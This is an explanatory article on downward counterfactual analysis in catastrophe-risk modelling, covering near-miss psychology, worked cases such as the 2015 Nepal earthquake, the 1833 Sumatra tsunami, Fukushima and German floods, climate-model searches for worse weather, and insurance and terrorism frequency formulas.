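# Downward counterfactual analysis: asking how past events and near-misses could have been worse

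## What a downward counterfactual is and why near-misses are neglected

Downward counterfactual analysis assesses risk by asking how an event or near-miss could have ended worse, then how that worse version could have been worse still. Its aim is to find dangerous scenarios that are missing from the historical record. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe-risk modeller at Risk Management Solutions (RMS), brought the idea from psychology into risk analysis in the second half of the 2010s. He wrote mainly for insurers, and other researchers have since applied the method to AI incidents.

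One of Woo's examples is a near-miss at San Francisco airport on the evening of 7 July 2017. The crew of Air Canada flight 759, arriving from Toronto, were cleared to land on one of the airport's two parallel runways but lined up with a taxiway, where four loaded airliners were waiting to take off. Woo and two co-authors describe the incident in the Lloyd's report *Reimagining history* (2017), written for the London insurance market. By their account, air traffic control ordered the crew to abort at 30 metres above the ground, and if they had pulled up five seconds later, the plane would have hit the third airliner in the queue. With more than 500 passengers involved, it could have been the worst accident in aviation history.

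Those figures came from early press coverage. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the plane sank to about 60 feet (18 metres), not 30 metres, and passed over the first two airliners before climbing away, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident*. AirlineRatings' *Air Canada's narrow escape captured on film* compares that height with the 56-foot tail of a Boeing 787. There were no injuries or damage.

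A downward counterfactual is a thought about how a past event could have turned out worse, such as "Five seconds later and they would have hit the third plane". An upward counterfactual is a thought about how it could have turned out better. The crew had not taken in the notice that the other runway was closed that night, so an upward counterfactual would be "if only they had read the notice properly". Behavioral Scientist's *What Can We Learn from the Solace of 'At Least'* points out that in everyday speech, downward thoughts tend to begin with "at least" and upward ones with "if only".

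The landing was also a near-miss, an event that caused little or no harm but could plausibly have caused much more. Definitions differ on the role of luck. Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025), working for the US Department of Defense, require only that an event could have had serious consequences but had few or none. Other researchers also require that chance prevented the disaster. At San Francisco, both a safeguard (the order to abort) and luck (the few seconds left) helped prevent disaster, so people can cite the event as proof either that the system works or that it nearly failed.

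### What a short record leaves out

Aviation investigators took this near-miss seriously and issued seven safety recommendations. But because it caused no injuries or damage, it added almost nothing to the loss data that insurers use. Risk estimates for rare disasters usually start from an event catalogue, a list of past events of one kind, such as the earthquakes in a region. Specialists then build a catastrophe model, a computer simulation of many possible disasters and the losses each would cause.

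Most catalogues of past events cover a short period compared with the intervals between the worst events. Suppose an earthquake of a certain size strikes a region once in 500 years on average, with the same independent chance every year. The probability that a 100-year catalogue contains no such earthquake is (1 − 1/500)^100, or about 82%. For an event that comes once in 1,000 years on average, it is about 90%. Modellers know this, so they simulate events that no catalogue contains. *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (Woo, 2019) argues that the simulated sets still miss crucial events, and that modellers have no formal criterion for telling whether a set is complete.

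A catalogue also records only how each event ended. In January 2013 Al Qaeda attackers seized the In Amenas gas plant in Algeria, intending to set off a massive explosion, but a stray terrorist bullet caused a blackout and the plant shut down automatically. Woo (2017) observes in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* that insurance records therefore list a hostage crisis and no petrochemical disaster. He argues that the actual past is one of many outcomes chance could have produced, and that analysts are wrong to treat it as the only possible one.

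### From psychology to catastrophe modelling

The vocabulary of counterfactuals predates its use in risk analysis. According to *Counterfactual Thinking* (De Brigard, 2025), the philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the word "counterfactual" in 1947, and work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1980s prompted experimental research into when and how people imagine alternatives to the past. Woo took his definition of a downward counterfactual from a 1997 article by the psychologist Neal Roese. *The Psychology of Counterfactual Thinking* (Roese, 2009) still sorts counterfactuals the same way, by whether the imagined outcome is better or worse than the real one.

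Woo's first paper on the subject appeared in a journal issue dated 2017, though he cites it as 2016. In it, he asks what perturbation, meaning a plausible change to a factor such as time, place or size, might have pushed a past event towards disaster, and how likely that change was. He co-wrote the Lloyd's report, published in October 2017, with Trevor Maynard of Lloyd's and Junaid Seria of the reinsurer SCOR. The report presented the term "downward counterfactual" to working insurers and added disaster scenarios, uses in pricing and a mathematical appendix.

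The 2019 paper turned the idea into a step-by-step search for any kind of hazard. It also made the boldest claim in this literature, that such a search can find "Black Swans", rare events without historical precedent that take everyone by surprise. *Reimagining the History of Extreme Events*, Woo's June 2022 editorial, repeated the claim and introduced six papers. Several were by other researchers, so the method no longer relied only on its founder's examples. One is a volcanologist's account of how the 1991 evacuation around Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines could have gone wrong, and another is a practical guide to the analysis. In the April 2025 lecture *Downward Counterfactuals*, Woo (2025) used the same definition as in 2019, but the emphasis had shifted to extreme natural hazards under climate change.

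### Why people rarely ask how it could have been worse

Woo blames the neglect partly on the effort involved and partly on outcome bias, an idea he takes from Kahneman. Outcome bias means judging a decision or a danger by how things turned out rather than by what one could have expected. Insurers, for example, hold a post-mortem after a bad loss but not after a profitable year, even if the profit depended on a storm that turned away at the last moment.

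The Lloyd's report uses the loss of the space shuttle Columbia to illustrate the harm of neglecting near-misses. In January 2003 a piece of foam insulation broke off at launch and struck the left wing, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on re-entry. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the earlier missions for which imagery existed, and in almost 10% of observable cases the loss was serious. Combining the frequency of serious foam loss with the chance that it causes critical damage would have given an estimate of the probability of losing a shuttle.

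It is a strong example, but people chose it after the accident. Sandman warns in *Interpreting Near Misses* that experts and journalists look for missed warnings after every serious accident and almost always find some, while nobody catalogues the near-misses that no accident followed. The foam figures show that NASA had evidence of a danger, but not how many other anomalies looked just as worrying in 2002 and came to nothing, which an engineer deciding what to fix would need to know.

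Woo's other explanation is that people mostly imagine how events could have gone better. In the 2019 paper he writes that nine out of ten counterfactual thoughts are upward, citing Roese's 1997 article, and adds that human beings are inherently optimistic. Psychologists generally do find that upward thoughts are more frequent, but the nine-in-ten ratio is less well supported. Woo gives no sample or setting for it, and two years earlier he and his Lloyd's co-authors had cited the same article only for the statement that upward thoughts are "much more common", so it is safer to rely on that weaker wording.

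Optimism may not explain much either. *Dispositional optimism weakly predicts upward, rather than downward, counterfactual thinking* (Gamlin, Smallman and colleagues, 2020) reports only a weak link in the direction Woo would expect. The research that De Brigard reviews suggests other reasons. People find it easier to imagine removing an unlikely element from the past than adding one, and they dwell more on abnormal events than on normal ones. A disaster is abnormal and its cause is easy to imagine away, whereas a flight that lands without injuries looks normal, and imagining a worse outcome means adding a misfortune.

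### What near-misses do to later decisions

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University, later joined by Matthew Cronin of George Mason University, have run experiments on how people respond to near-misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley first asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one and quite differently from the one who failed. This is outcome bias, because they gave the near-miss manager credit for a mission that luck had saved.

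In the next experiments, participants made risky choices themselves. In one, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data and gave one group an extra paragraph describing near-misses. In another, a computer exercise with payoffs at stake, students entered daily operating decisions and could consult estimates of wheel damage. People who knew of near-misses chose the riskier option more often. They had not necessarily concluded that failure was less probable, but the danger felt smaller to them. If that is right, giving them better statistics will do little to correct them.

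Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a 2011 study by the same team in which professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after experiencing a near-miss. They bought less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate.

Near-misses can make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how they interpret them. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) varied how participants understood a near-miss in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. Participants who saw the near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to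 take precautions. The pattern held across all three settings and among people with different levels of expertise. In *Close encounters*, Dillon calls the first interpretation "resilient", because the system seems to have coped, and the second "vulnerable".

Dillon and Tinsley (2015) added a comparison group in a later pair of experiments, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. They told some participants facing a hurricane about an earlier harmless near-miss, told others about a near-miss with some conspicuous harm, and told the rest about neither. Participants who had heard of the harmless near-miss were the least likely to protect themselves. They were as willing to take risks as the other participants but had become more optimistic, which explained at least part of the difference in how they acted.

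### Comfort or alarm

Downward counterfactuals usually comfort people, which is awkward for Woo, who wants them to worry underwriters and safety officials. An influential theory that Roese and James Olson published in 1995 holds that upward and downward thoughts serve different purposes. A footballer who thinks "if I had aimed more to the left, I would have scored" is preparing for the next match. Someone who walks away from a car accident thinking "at least I was not seriously injured" is looking for comfort. Observers rated the facial expressions of Olympic bronze medallists at 7.1 on average and those of silver medallists at 4.8, roughly neutral. Researchers concluded that the bronze winners were comparing themselves with athletes who won nothing and the silver winners with the champion.

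The theory has since become less strict. De Brigard notes that not every downward thought brings relief, citing 2003 work by Keith Markman and Matthew McMullen. They distinguish comparing reality with the imagined outcome, which makes reality look good, from imagining that outcome vividly as though it were happening, which can be frightening. Dillon's two readings of a near-miss fit this distinction well. People who think "it was avoided" compare the present with a disaster and are satisfied, while people who think "it almost happened" keep their attention on the disaster and how little prevented it. On this view, asking how the San Francisco landing could have been worse will alarm people if the answer focuses on the five seconds and soothe them if it focuses on the order to abort.

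The experiments support this only in part. In some of them, the "vulnerable" version of a near-miss included real damage, so participants were reacting to a reported fact, whereas a downward counterfactual offers only imagined damage. Dillon also reports that people with the vulnerable version take more precautions than people with the resilient version, but this comparison doesn't show whether they take more than people who heard of no near-miss at all. The right framing may only cancel the complacency that the near-miss created.

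Individuals also differ: *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* reports a questionnaire of 298 people in which some leaned towards the resilient reading and others towards the vulnerable one, whatever the event. Nearly all of this evidence comes from written scenarios. Reinhardt's *Imagining Worse than Reality* compared survey respondents with hurricane evacuees and found stronger reactions to hypothetical hurricanes than to real ones, so the effects found with written scenarios may be weaker in real events. When Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina in 1996 after people there had evacuated, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year.

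A study of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions between 1989 and 2010, reported in Design World, found that the agency recognised near-misses more often when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. This is a correlation in one agency's records, but it comes from real missions rather than experiments. Woo's method may also depend less on emotion than the experiments imply, because an analyst who feels relieved after imagining the collision at San Francisco can still write it down as a scenario and estimate its cost. Fear, or the lack of it, matters more for the managers who must then decide whether to spend money on the result.

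## How the search for worse outcomes works, with cases from natural hazards

Woo designed the search in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* to continue beyond the first worse ending to a near-miss, which is easy to imagine.

He writes the loss from an event as a function, L(X1, X2, ..., XN). Each X is a factor that shaped the event, such as the size of an earthquake, the hour it struck, the strength of the buildings or the decisions of officials. If analysts knew this function, they could look for its highest values mathematically and would have their list of worst cases. But nobody can write down how all the factors combine, and it is often unclear which combinations are possible at all. Events that really happened were certainly possible, so Woo starts from those:

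1. Choose a notable historical event.
2. Find a plausible change that would have raised the loss by a modest amount, perhaps 10%.
3. Look for further changes that would have raised it more.
4. Stop when nobody can suggest a plausible way to make it worse.

Woo suggests searching for worse outcomes as a group, like a Victorian parlour game. Players take turns proposing a change to the event that would increase the loss, and anyone without an idea misses a turn. He prefers groups because people differ a lot in how well they imagine disasters.

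The first trial took place on 26 and 27 August 2019 at the Earth Observatory of Singapore, with 28 participants from six countries. Among other events, they discussed the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck the coast of Ecuador in April 2016, and found two main ways it could have gone worse. Bridges that rescuers needed could have failed, or the government could have decided not to call in the army, a controversial step in a country that a military junta once ruled. Without the army's air ambulances and other resources, rescue and evacuation would have been much less efficient, and a major aftershock could have hurt more people. Woo gives no loss figures for either scenario. The trial shows that a group can produce ideas this way, though an ordinary brainstorming session might have produced the same ones.

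### Four kinds of change

Woo describes four main kinds of perturbation. These examples all come from his 2019 paper:

| Kind | What happened | A worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An earthquake struck Nepal on a Saturday in 2015, when schools were empty | It strikes during lessons |
| Energy | The 1999 Kocaeli earthquake in Turkey killed 17,000 people | The rupture runs on westwards past Istanbul and the death toll triples |
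| Place | Hurricane Irma headed for Miami at Category 5 in 2017, then veered west and weakened | It stays on course |
| Human decision | Thailand's Chao Phraya basin escaped extensive flooding in 1995 | Dam operators release too little water before the monsoon, as they did in 2011 after similar rainfall |

Analysts can also combine changes. With ten settings for each of the four kinds of change, a single event has 10,000 versions. Woo therefore keeps only the physically plausible alternatives to each event and concentrates on the most plausible of them. Together, the alternatives for all the events in a catalogue cover part of the range of possible disasters, and a longer catalogue covers more of it.

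It isn't always obvious which change would make an outcome worse. In *To find a Black Swan event, think about the unthinkable*, Tripathy-Lang (2020) considers an earthquake that struck Sumatra at about 10 p.m. in 1833 and asks whether 2 a.m. would have been worse. Bed is statistically the safest place to be in a modern American building, but houses in 1830s Indonesia may have been more likely to collapse on people sleeping in them. An analyst therefore has to know something about the buildings to judge whether a different hour would have been worse.

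### Nepal, 2015: a different time of the week

The magnitude 7.8 Nepal earthquake struck at 11:56 a.m. on Saturday 25 April 2015. It damaged about three quarters of a million buildings and killed about 9,000 people. Most people in the countryside were outdoors, and Saturday is the only day when schools and offices close everywhere.

Woo first supposes that the earthquake had struck at night. Fewer than 20% of rural people are usually indoors around noon, so he estimates that casualties might have been about five times higher.

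Woo then imagines the earthquake striking during school hours. It wrecked about 26,000 classrooms, which could have held half a million children at 20 pupils each. One death per wrecked classroom would bring the toll to more than 25,000. Woo puts the chance that an earthquake would strike during lessons at up to about 20%. He doesn't show the calculation, but six hours a day on six days a week is 36 of 168 hours, or 21%, before allowing for holidays.

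The argument is strongest on timing, since earthquakes occur independently of school hours. The death toll is less certain. One death per classroom means about one pupil in 20 dies. If one in 50 died, the total would be about 10,000. Woo also cites a late-1990s forecast by Nepal's National Society for Earthquake Technology of 29,000 deaths if a severe earthquake struck during school hours. But that forecast was for the Kathmandu Valley, and the shaking in 2015 was only about a third of what the building code assumes. The forecast also shows that Nepalese engineers had recognised the danger without Woo's method more than 15 years before the 2015 earthquake.

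The example doesn't follow Woo's procedure closely either. It goes from 9,000 deaths to more than 25,000 in one jump, which would take eleven steps of 10%. By Woo's own figures, a night-time earthquake would be worse than one during school hours, with around 45,000 deaths, and night takes up more of the week than lessons do. The school version stands out because the victims are children and a government can fix the problem it reveals.

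### Sumatra, 1833: a different place

Woo's most ambitious example starts with the Sumatra earthquake of 25 November 1833. Most of its tsunami spread into the open ocean south of India and Sri Lanka, so few people outside Indonesia have heard of it. In 1999 geologists published new evidence from corals, whose growth records changes in sea level. It suggested a magnitude of 8.8 to 9.2, where earlier estimates had been 8.7 or 8.8. Woo argues that someone reading that paper in 1999 could have reasoned as follows:

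1. The 1833 earthquake may have reached magnitude 9.2.
2. An earthquake in 1861 broke the same fault zone further northwest, so the 1833 rupture could have extended that way too.
3. It could have happened 1,000 km to the northwest.
4. From there, the tsunami would have devastated southeast India, Sri Lanka and Thailand.
5. The Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system, so the death toll would have been catastrophic.

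On 26 December 2004 an earthquake in that northern area caused a tsunami that killed 230,000 people. About 50,000 of them were in India and Sri Lanka, which the tsunami took roughly two hours to reach. Woo thinks that even an improvised warning system could have reduced that number.

### The hindsight objection

Woo built this chain after 2004, when he already knew where it had to end. The third step moves the earthquake to the site of the 2004 disaster, but nothing in the first two steps singles out that site. To support this step, he cites a US Geological Survey hazard model from September 2004, which nobody could have read in 1999. He also presents only the chain that came true. An analyst in 1999 could have started from many other earthquakes and moved each in several directions, with no way of knowing which resulting scenario most deserved a warning system.

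Woo replies that a risk analyst's job is to assess what could happen, not to predict it. The coral evidence was in print almost six years before the 2004 tsunami, so people could have done the search with what they knew at the time. He accepts that the method depends on the known record, and that it would have given no foresight into the tsunami if the 1833 earthquake had been unknown.

The 2004 hazard model already allowed for a magnitude 9.2 earthquake anywhere along the Sumatra fault zone, so seismologists had reached the third step without Woo's method. But like most such models, it covered only ground shaking, not tsunamis. Someone who kept asking how the 1833 earthquake could have been worse would probably have thought of a tsunami. The example is therefore good evidence that a search could have found the disaster, but weaker evidence that the search would have singled it out from all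 the other possible disasters.

It is also unclear whether anyone would have acted. An intergovernmental commission had recommended an Indian Ocean warning system before the disaster, but nobody built one. Rick Murnane, who runs a company that analyses cyclone hazards, told Tripathy-Lang that knowing about a danger doesn't necessarily lead people to act.

To test the method fairly, analysts would have to choose a set of past events, publish every scenario their search produced, and wait to see what happened. They would then count how many later surprises were on the list, taking its length into account because a longer list will match more events by chance. They would also need to compare the result with those from existing catastrophe models and from experts who had only brainstormed.

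Woo's 2019 paper puts some scenarios on record but contains no such test. One scenario is an earthquake of nearly magnitude 7.9 on the Hetao Rift west of Beijing, where earthquakes since 1900 have been between magnitude 6 and 7. Another is a flood in New Orleans when an early-season hurricane arrives while the Mississippi is already high. Hurricane Barry arrived in those conditions in July 2019 but did not cause that disaster.

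Two older predictions can already be compared with later events. In *Downward counterfactual analysis of multi-risk cascades*, Gargiulo, Woo and colleagues (2023) point out that the 2017 Lloyd's report included a pandemic caused by a more contagious relative of the MERS coronavirus. The report came out more than two years before Covid-19, when British planners were preparing only for influenza. The prediction was a success, although MERS had already shown that coronaviruses were dangerous.

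The other prediction concerns Turkey. In 2018 Woo and a co-author studied "runaway" earthquakes on the country's North Anatolian Fault. In a runaway earthquake, a rupture spreads along several sections of a fault. In February 2023 a runaway sequence on the East Anatolian Fault killed tens of thousands of people in southeastern Turkey. Gargiulo and colleagues extend the argument to this fault only after the disaster, so the prediction was right about the mechanism but wrong about the place.

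### Setting the rules before the search

In *Modeling Downward Counterfactual Events* (2020), Lin, Jenkins and colleagues, including Woo, propose reducing hindsight by limiting the analyst's choices in advance. The analyst must first state which changes are acceptable and when the search will end, for example at a certain number of deaths or a breach of a building standard. Under the strictest rule, no step may make the event less probable. The analyst then makes one change at a time, keeping it only if the outcome is worse, until the search reaches the end point. The team also expands Woo's four kinds of change to ten, adding coinciding events and population growth, among others.

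Researchers applied downward counterfactual analysis to five events that affected Singapore. The best example is the June 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which coincided with a typhoon. When they simulated the eruption several days earlier, without the typhoon, the ash at Singapore's airport, over 2,000 km away, reached more than five times today's no-fly limit. This worse scenario was also more likely than the actual one, since eruptions don't usually coincide with typhoons.

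Their earthquake example is weaker. They took a small earthquake from elsewhere on the same tectonic plate, placed it at a random point in Malaysia to represent a poorly recorded one from 1922, and moved it in three steps until it was under Singapore. The shaking in the city centre rose from 0.125% to 10.5% of the acceleration due to gravity, more than twice the 4.5% in the building code. The team treated every location as equally likely because nobody knows which are more likely. This assumption satisfies their rule about probability, but it isn't evidence that such an earthquake could happen under Singapore. They acknowledge that the results are very uncertain, and that researchers still choose which changes to try and in what order.

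### Fukushima: following a disaster further

Gargiulo and colleagues apply the method to cascades, in which a natural hazard and human failings set off one loss after another. Their main case is the nuclear accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. Three of the plant's six reactors were offline for maintenance when the tsunami hit, and the prevailing west wind carried most of the radioactivity out over the Pacific.

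In the worse version, all six reactors are running, which might double the release. The wind blows south and rain brings the radioactivity down over Ibaraki and Chiba prefectures, contaminating the Edo River, the source of 38% of Tokyo's water. Foreign governments advise their citizens to leave Tokyo, some residents follow, and businesses and supply chains break down. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which events depend on which others, represents this scenario so that analysts can attach a probability to each link.

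They estimate a 22.5% chance that all the reactors would have been running and the wind blowing towards the two prefectures. They don't give the two probabilities they multiplied, but they say reactors are typically offline about 10% of the time, so they may have multiplied 0.9 by a 0.25 chance of that wind. If so, the calculation treats six reactors as one. With independent maintenance schedules, all six would be running only 53% of the time (0.9^6), and the combined chance would be about 13%. Neither figure includes the rain or the panic, so the chance of the whole cascade is lower.

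### Moving real storms across a map

Floods suit the method well because hydrologists can calculate what would have happened if a recorded storm had fallen elsewhere. The idea is almost a century old but has become much more widely used with modern computing, according to a post on the European Geosciences Union's hydrology blog (EGU, 2025). The post uses the term "downward counterfactuals" for the worse versions.

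Merz, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) simulated Germany's ten costliest floods with the rainfall shifted by tens of kilometres. The simulated floods broke the existing record at 369 of 516 river gauges, so at most gauges the worst flood on record is a poor guide to how bad a flood could be.

*It could have been much worse* (Vorogushyn, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines the July 2021 flood on the River Ahr in western Germany, which killed 134 people even though much of the heaviest rain fell outside the river's catchment. The researchers moved the rainfall in steps of about 4.5 km and ran 25 scenarios through models of the river and the flooded land. A shift of 15 to 25 km to the east raised the peak flow by about 32% at the town of Altenahr and by up to 160% on some tributaries. The average floodwater depth around Altenahr rose by up to 1.25 metres.

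They also give a physical reason to think the shift was plausible. The heaviest rain followed the path of the moist air, not the high ground, so a low-pressure system in a slightly different position would have moved the rain. They credit Woo's 2019 paper and use his term. Their study is a more convincing use of his idea than most of his own examples, because they change one thing, explain why that change could have happened and calculate the result.

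### Computing worse weather

Woo thought the loss function was too poorly understood to search mathematically. Climate researchers avoid this problem by replacing the total loss with one quantity that a model can calculate, such as temperature. Their work resembles his search, but it grew out of weather forecasting and goes by other names.

Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, worked on the heatwave that hit the Pacific Northwest in June 2021. They used NeuralGCM, a climate model that combines physical equations with a neural network. It lets a computer work out how each small change in the starting weather would affect the temperature days later. They started with the weather eight days before the peak and adjusted it repeatedly to make the heatwave hotter. In simplified form, the computer minimised this quantity:

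heat term + λ × (change in the starting weather)²

The heat term gets smaller as the region gets hotter. The second term penalises large changes, with λ setting the strength of the penalty, and serves the same purpose as plausibility in Woo's method. After 75 rounds of adjustment, the simulated heatwave was up to 3.7°C hotter than the worst of 75 ordinary runs. It was not necessarily that much hotter than the real heatwave, because the model underestimated the real peak by about 6°C when started eight days ahead. The model also leaves out the effect of dry soil, which tends to make heatwaves worse. The researchers say others should test the result in a conventional weather model.

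Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used the same technique in *Gray Swan Factory* to turn ordinary hurricanes into simulated disasters. A "gray swan" is a plausible extreme event that nobody has yet observed. Hurricane Fiona moved north towards Canada in 2022. When they made small changes to the weather around it, the simulated storm turned west into the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. Its central pressure fell to 919 hectopascals, compared with 940 for Sandy (lower pressure means a stronger storm). They got similar results with four other hurricanes.

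Hakim and Agrawal then made 1,000 random changes of about the same size to Fiona's starting weather, and none produced anything like that storm. So a small change can still be unlikely. This matters for Woo's method too, because people naturally judge a near-miss by how little would have needed to change. Hakim and Agrawal say their storms are plausible, but that the method doesn't show how probable they are.

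Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extremes on Rewind* that these searches also stay close to the weather that occurred. They worked backwards, using an AI model to generate 1,000 different 66-hour histories that all end in the same extreme event. The histories varied widely, but some were unrealistic. For the 2021 heatwave, every history started too warm and stayed warm, whereas the real heat built up quickly.

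Finkel and O'Gorman (2026), in *Boosting ensembles for statistics of tails at conditionally optimal advance split times*, distinguish between finding the worst possible event and estimating how often severe events happen, and use "ensemble boosting" for the second. They take moderately extreme events from a simulation, change each slightly a short time before its peak and see how much worse it becomes. Because this produces far more extremes than would occur naturally, they give each one less weight when calculating probabilities. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, the method gave accurate probabilities for very rare events if the changes were made at the right time. Changes made too late hardly altered the event, and changes made too early lost the conditions that had led to it.

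## From imagined outcomes to probabilities in insurance and terrorism modelling

To price a risk, an insurer needs to know how often a bad outcome is likely to happen as well as what it would look like. The mathematical appendix to the Lloyd's report gives a way to estimate this frequency for disasters with little or no loss data. The method starts from precursors, which are states that can lead to a disaster but often do not, such as volcanic unrest or a terrorist plot. Precursors are usually more common than the disasters, so there is more data on them.

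### From precursor to hazard to loss

In the appendix, a precursor may turn into a hazard, as when volcanic unrest becomes an eruption, and the hazard may then cause a loss. If the precursors are independent of one another, the calculation is:

annual frequency of L > L_T = Σ_j f(I_j) × Pr(L > L_T | I_j)

L is the loss, and L_T is a threshold the insurer chooses, such as $1 billion. I_j is the jth type of precursor, and f(I_j) is the average number of times it occurs each year. Pr(L > L_T | I_j) is the probability that the loss exceeds the threshold once that precursor has occurred. Σ_j sums the results over all types of precursor.

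Because this last probability is hard to estimate directly, Woo and his co-authors split it into two parts:

Pr(L > L_T | I_j) = Σ_k Pr(L > L_T | H_k) × Pr(H_k | I_j)

H_k is the kth hazard, for example an eruption of a certain size. Catastrophe modellers already have engineering studies of how much damage a given hazard does. They use counterfactual analysis to estimate Pr(H_k | I_j), the probability that precursor I_j turns into hazard H_k. Analysts look at past precursors, including those that didn't lead to a hazard, and ask what they could have become.

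Insurers usually want an exceedance probability, the probability that losses in a given period exceed a stated amount. If losses above that amount occur independently at an average rate of F per year, the annual exceedance probability is 1 − e^(−F). For rare events, this is almost equal to F, so a rate of 1% a year gives a probability of 0.995%. Repeating the calculation for many amounts produces a curve showing how likely losses are to exceed each one.

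The simple sum fails when precursors influence each other. In the appendix's hurricane example, El Niño and sea temperature both affect where storms form, so the modeller needs a probability for each combination of the three.

### Montserrat's failed eruptions

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began erupting in 1995, and in 1997 it destroyed the island's capital, Plymouth. The standard catalogue of the world's volcanoes, published in 1994, listed only one eruption there, in 1630. One eruption in 364 years is a rate of about 0.27% a year.

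The catalogue left out three periods of unrest, in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s. Woo treats them as failed eruptions and uses a short version of the formula, Pr(E) = f(U) × Pr(E|U), where U is unrest and E is an eruption. Three episodes in a century make f(U) about 0.03 a year. He puts the resulting eruption rate at about 1% a year, nearly four times the catalogue's rate. This implies each episode had a one-in-three chance of becoming an eruption.

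Woo gives the final rate without stating the one-in-three figure or showing how he arrived at it, though he says analysts could estimate it with a Bayesian network of the volcano's behaviour. Three episodes are too few to establish the figure. If each had a one-in-three chance of becoming an eruption, there would still be no eruption about 30% of the time. That would rise to 73% if the chance were one in ten, and the eruption rate would then be 0.3% a year, almost the same as the catalogue's. The higher rate therefore depends on a judgement about how close the volcano came to erupting. Seismologists who studied the 1960s unrest provide some support for that judgement, because they concluded before 1995 that the risk of an eruption soon was abnormally high.

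Other counterfactual probabilities have a firmer basis. In September 2004, forecasters at one stage gave Hurricane Ivan a 25% chance of hitting New Orleans as an extreme storm. Ivan turned away, but Hurricane Katrina devastated the city the following year. In February 2013 a storm surge reached Boston at low tide, and the Lloyd's report puts the chance of it arriving at high tide at about one in six. The Ivan figure comes from a forecast made at the time and the Boston figure from the timing of the tides, so neither depends on knowing about a later disaster.

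### How much luck a century of hurricanes contains

Chance can distort even a long record of a hazard. Woo and his co-authors show this with a simulation of Atlantic hurricanes. They chose a period of 110 years because records of hurricanes reaching land have been reliable for roughly that long. They assumed that a hurricane model was exactly right, used it to generate 110 years of storms, calculated the average annual loss, and repeated the exercise many times.

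In 95% of these simulated histories, the average annual loss was between 69% and 142% of its true value. The histories averaged 4.4 landfalls by category 5 storms, but anything from 1 to 10 was consistent with the model. An insurer who set prices from the luckiest of these histories would charge about 31% too little, and one who used the unluckiest would charge 42% too much. The real uncertainty is larger, because nobody knows the true model.

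This is a good reason not to adjust a catastrophe model until it matches past losses. But simulating histories differs from the downward search because the simulations include better outcomes as well as worse ones. Every storm also comes from an existing model, so any type of disaster missing from the model will be missing from the simulated histories too.

### What insurers could do with the numbers

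The Lloyd's report suggests using counterfactuals in three of an insurer's main tasks: setting prices, limiting exposure and deciding how much capital to hold.

Pricing is hardest where no commercial catastrophe model exists. The report's examples include floods in Saudi Arabia and wildfires in Canada, where a price may rest on a single past loss. Woo and his co-authors propose the following procedure:

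1. Identify the conditions behind the known losses and near-misses, such as rainfall, wind and tides.
2. Combine those conditions into a large set of simulated years, including plausible combinations that nobody has observed.
3. Calculate the loss in each year and apply the terms of the insurance contract.
4. Take the average loss across all the years as the basic price of the risk.

If a model omits a secondary danger, such as a tsunami after an earthquake, the insurer can estimate the extra damage and add it to the relevant events in the model.

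Insurers also limit how much they could lose in any one region. If a hazard has been modelled, they often measure this potential loss as the amount that has a 1-in-100 chance of being exceeded in a year, or a 1-in-250 chance for earthquakes. Without a model, they usually add up the most they could owe on every policy. A counterfactual scenario, such as a wildfire spreading over a real map of insured buildings, would give a more realistic figure than this total.

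The EU's Solvency II rules require insurers to assess extreme losses when calculating how much capital they need. In 2014 the EU's insurance regulator acknowledged that several decades with few losses are not enough to estimate a one-in-200-year loss for any natural hazard. Much of the calibration therefore relied on expert judgement. Woo and his co-authors suggest adding their simulated years to insurers' capital models, so that at least some of this judgement starts from real events.

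Woo's 2017 paper adds reverse stress testing, which means starting from a specified loss and working out how it could happen. An insurer worried about a $150 billion hurricane, for example, could start with Hurricane Irma in 2017. The Lloyd's report, written soon after the storm, gives a forecast of $35 billion to $55 billion in insurance claims and cites an estimate of $150 billion if Irma had struck Miami at Category 4. Downward counterfactual analysis is best suited to this use, because an insurer can check whether it would survive the loss without knowing how probable it is.

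There is little evidence that insurers adopted these ideas, at least in the first few years. The Lloyd's report presents them mostly as proposals and cites one practical application, a 2016 study by Seria of how the Fort McMurray wildfire in Canada could have developed differently. It also mentions insurers were discussing how much worse Irma and Hurricane Matthew could have been, which might affect how much reinsurance they bought. Two years later, in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*, Woo still called systematic searches "very uncommon" even among catastrophe modellers, although he noted that researchers assessing infrastructure risks had begun to use the terminology.

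### Foiled plots as precursors

The precursor formula suits terrorism because Western security services have stopped many plots since 9/11 and few major attacks have succeeded. Each precursor is a type of plot, such as a vehicle bombing, and each hazard is a successful attack on a particular target. The chance that a plot leads to a given hazard depends on whether the security services stop it, whether the weapon works and which target the plotters choose.

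Woo estimates the chance that security services stop a plot from the number of people involved. Investigators trace a suspect's contacts, then the contacts of those contacts, so every additional plotter gives them another way to discover the plot. His estimates for Western countries closely follow a simple formula, 1 − 0.74^n, where n is the number of plotters:

| Plotters | Woo's chance of interdiction | 1 − 0.74^n |
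|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 46% | 45% |
| 3 | 60% | 59% |
| 4 | 70% | 70% |
| 6 | 84% | 84% |
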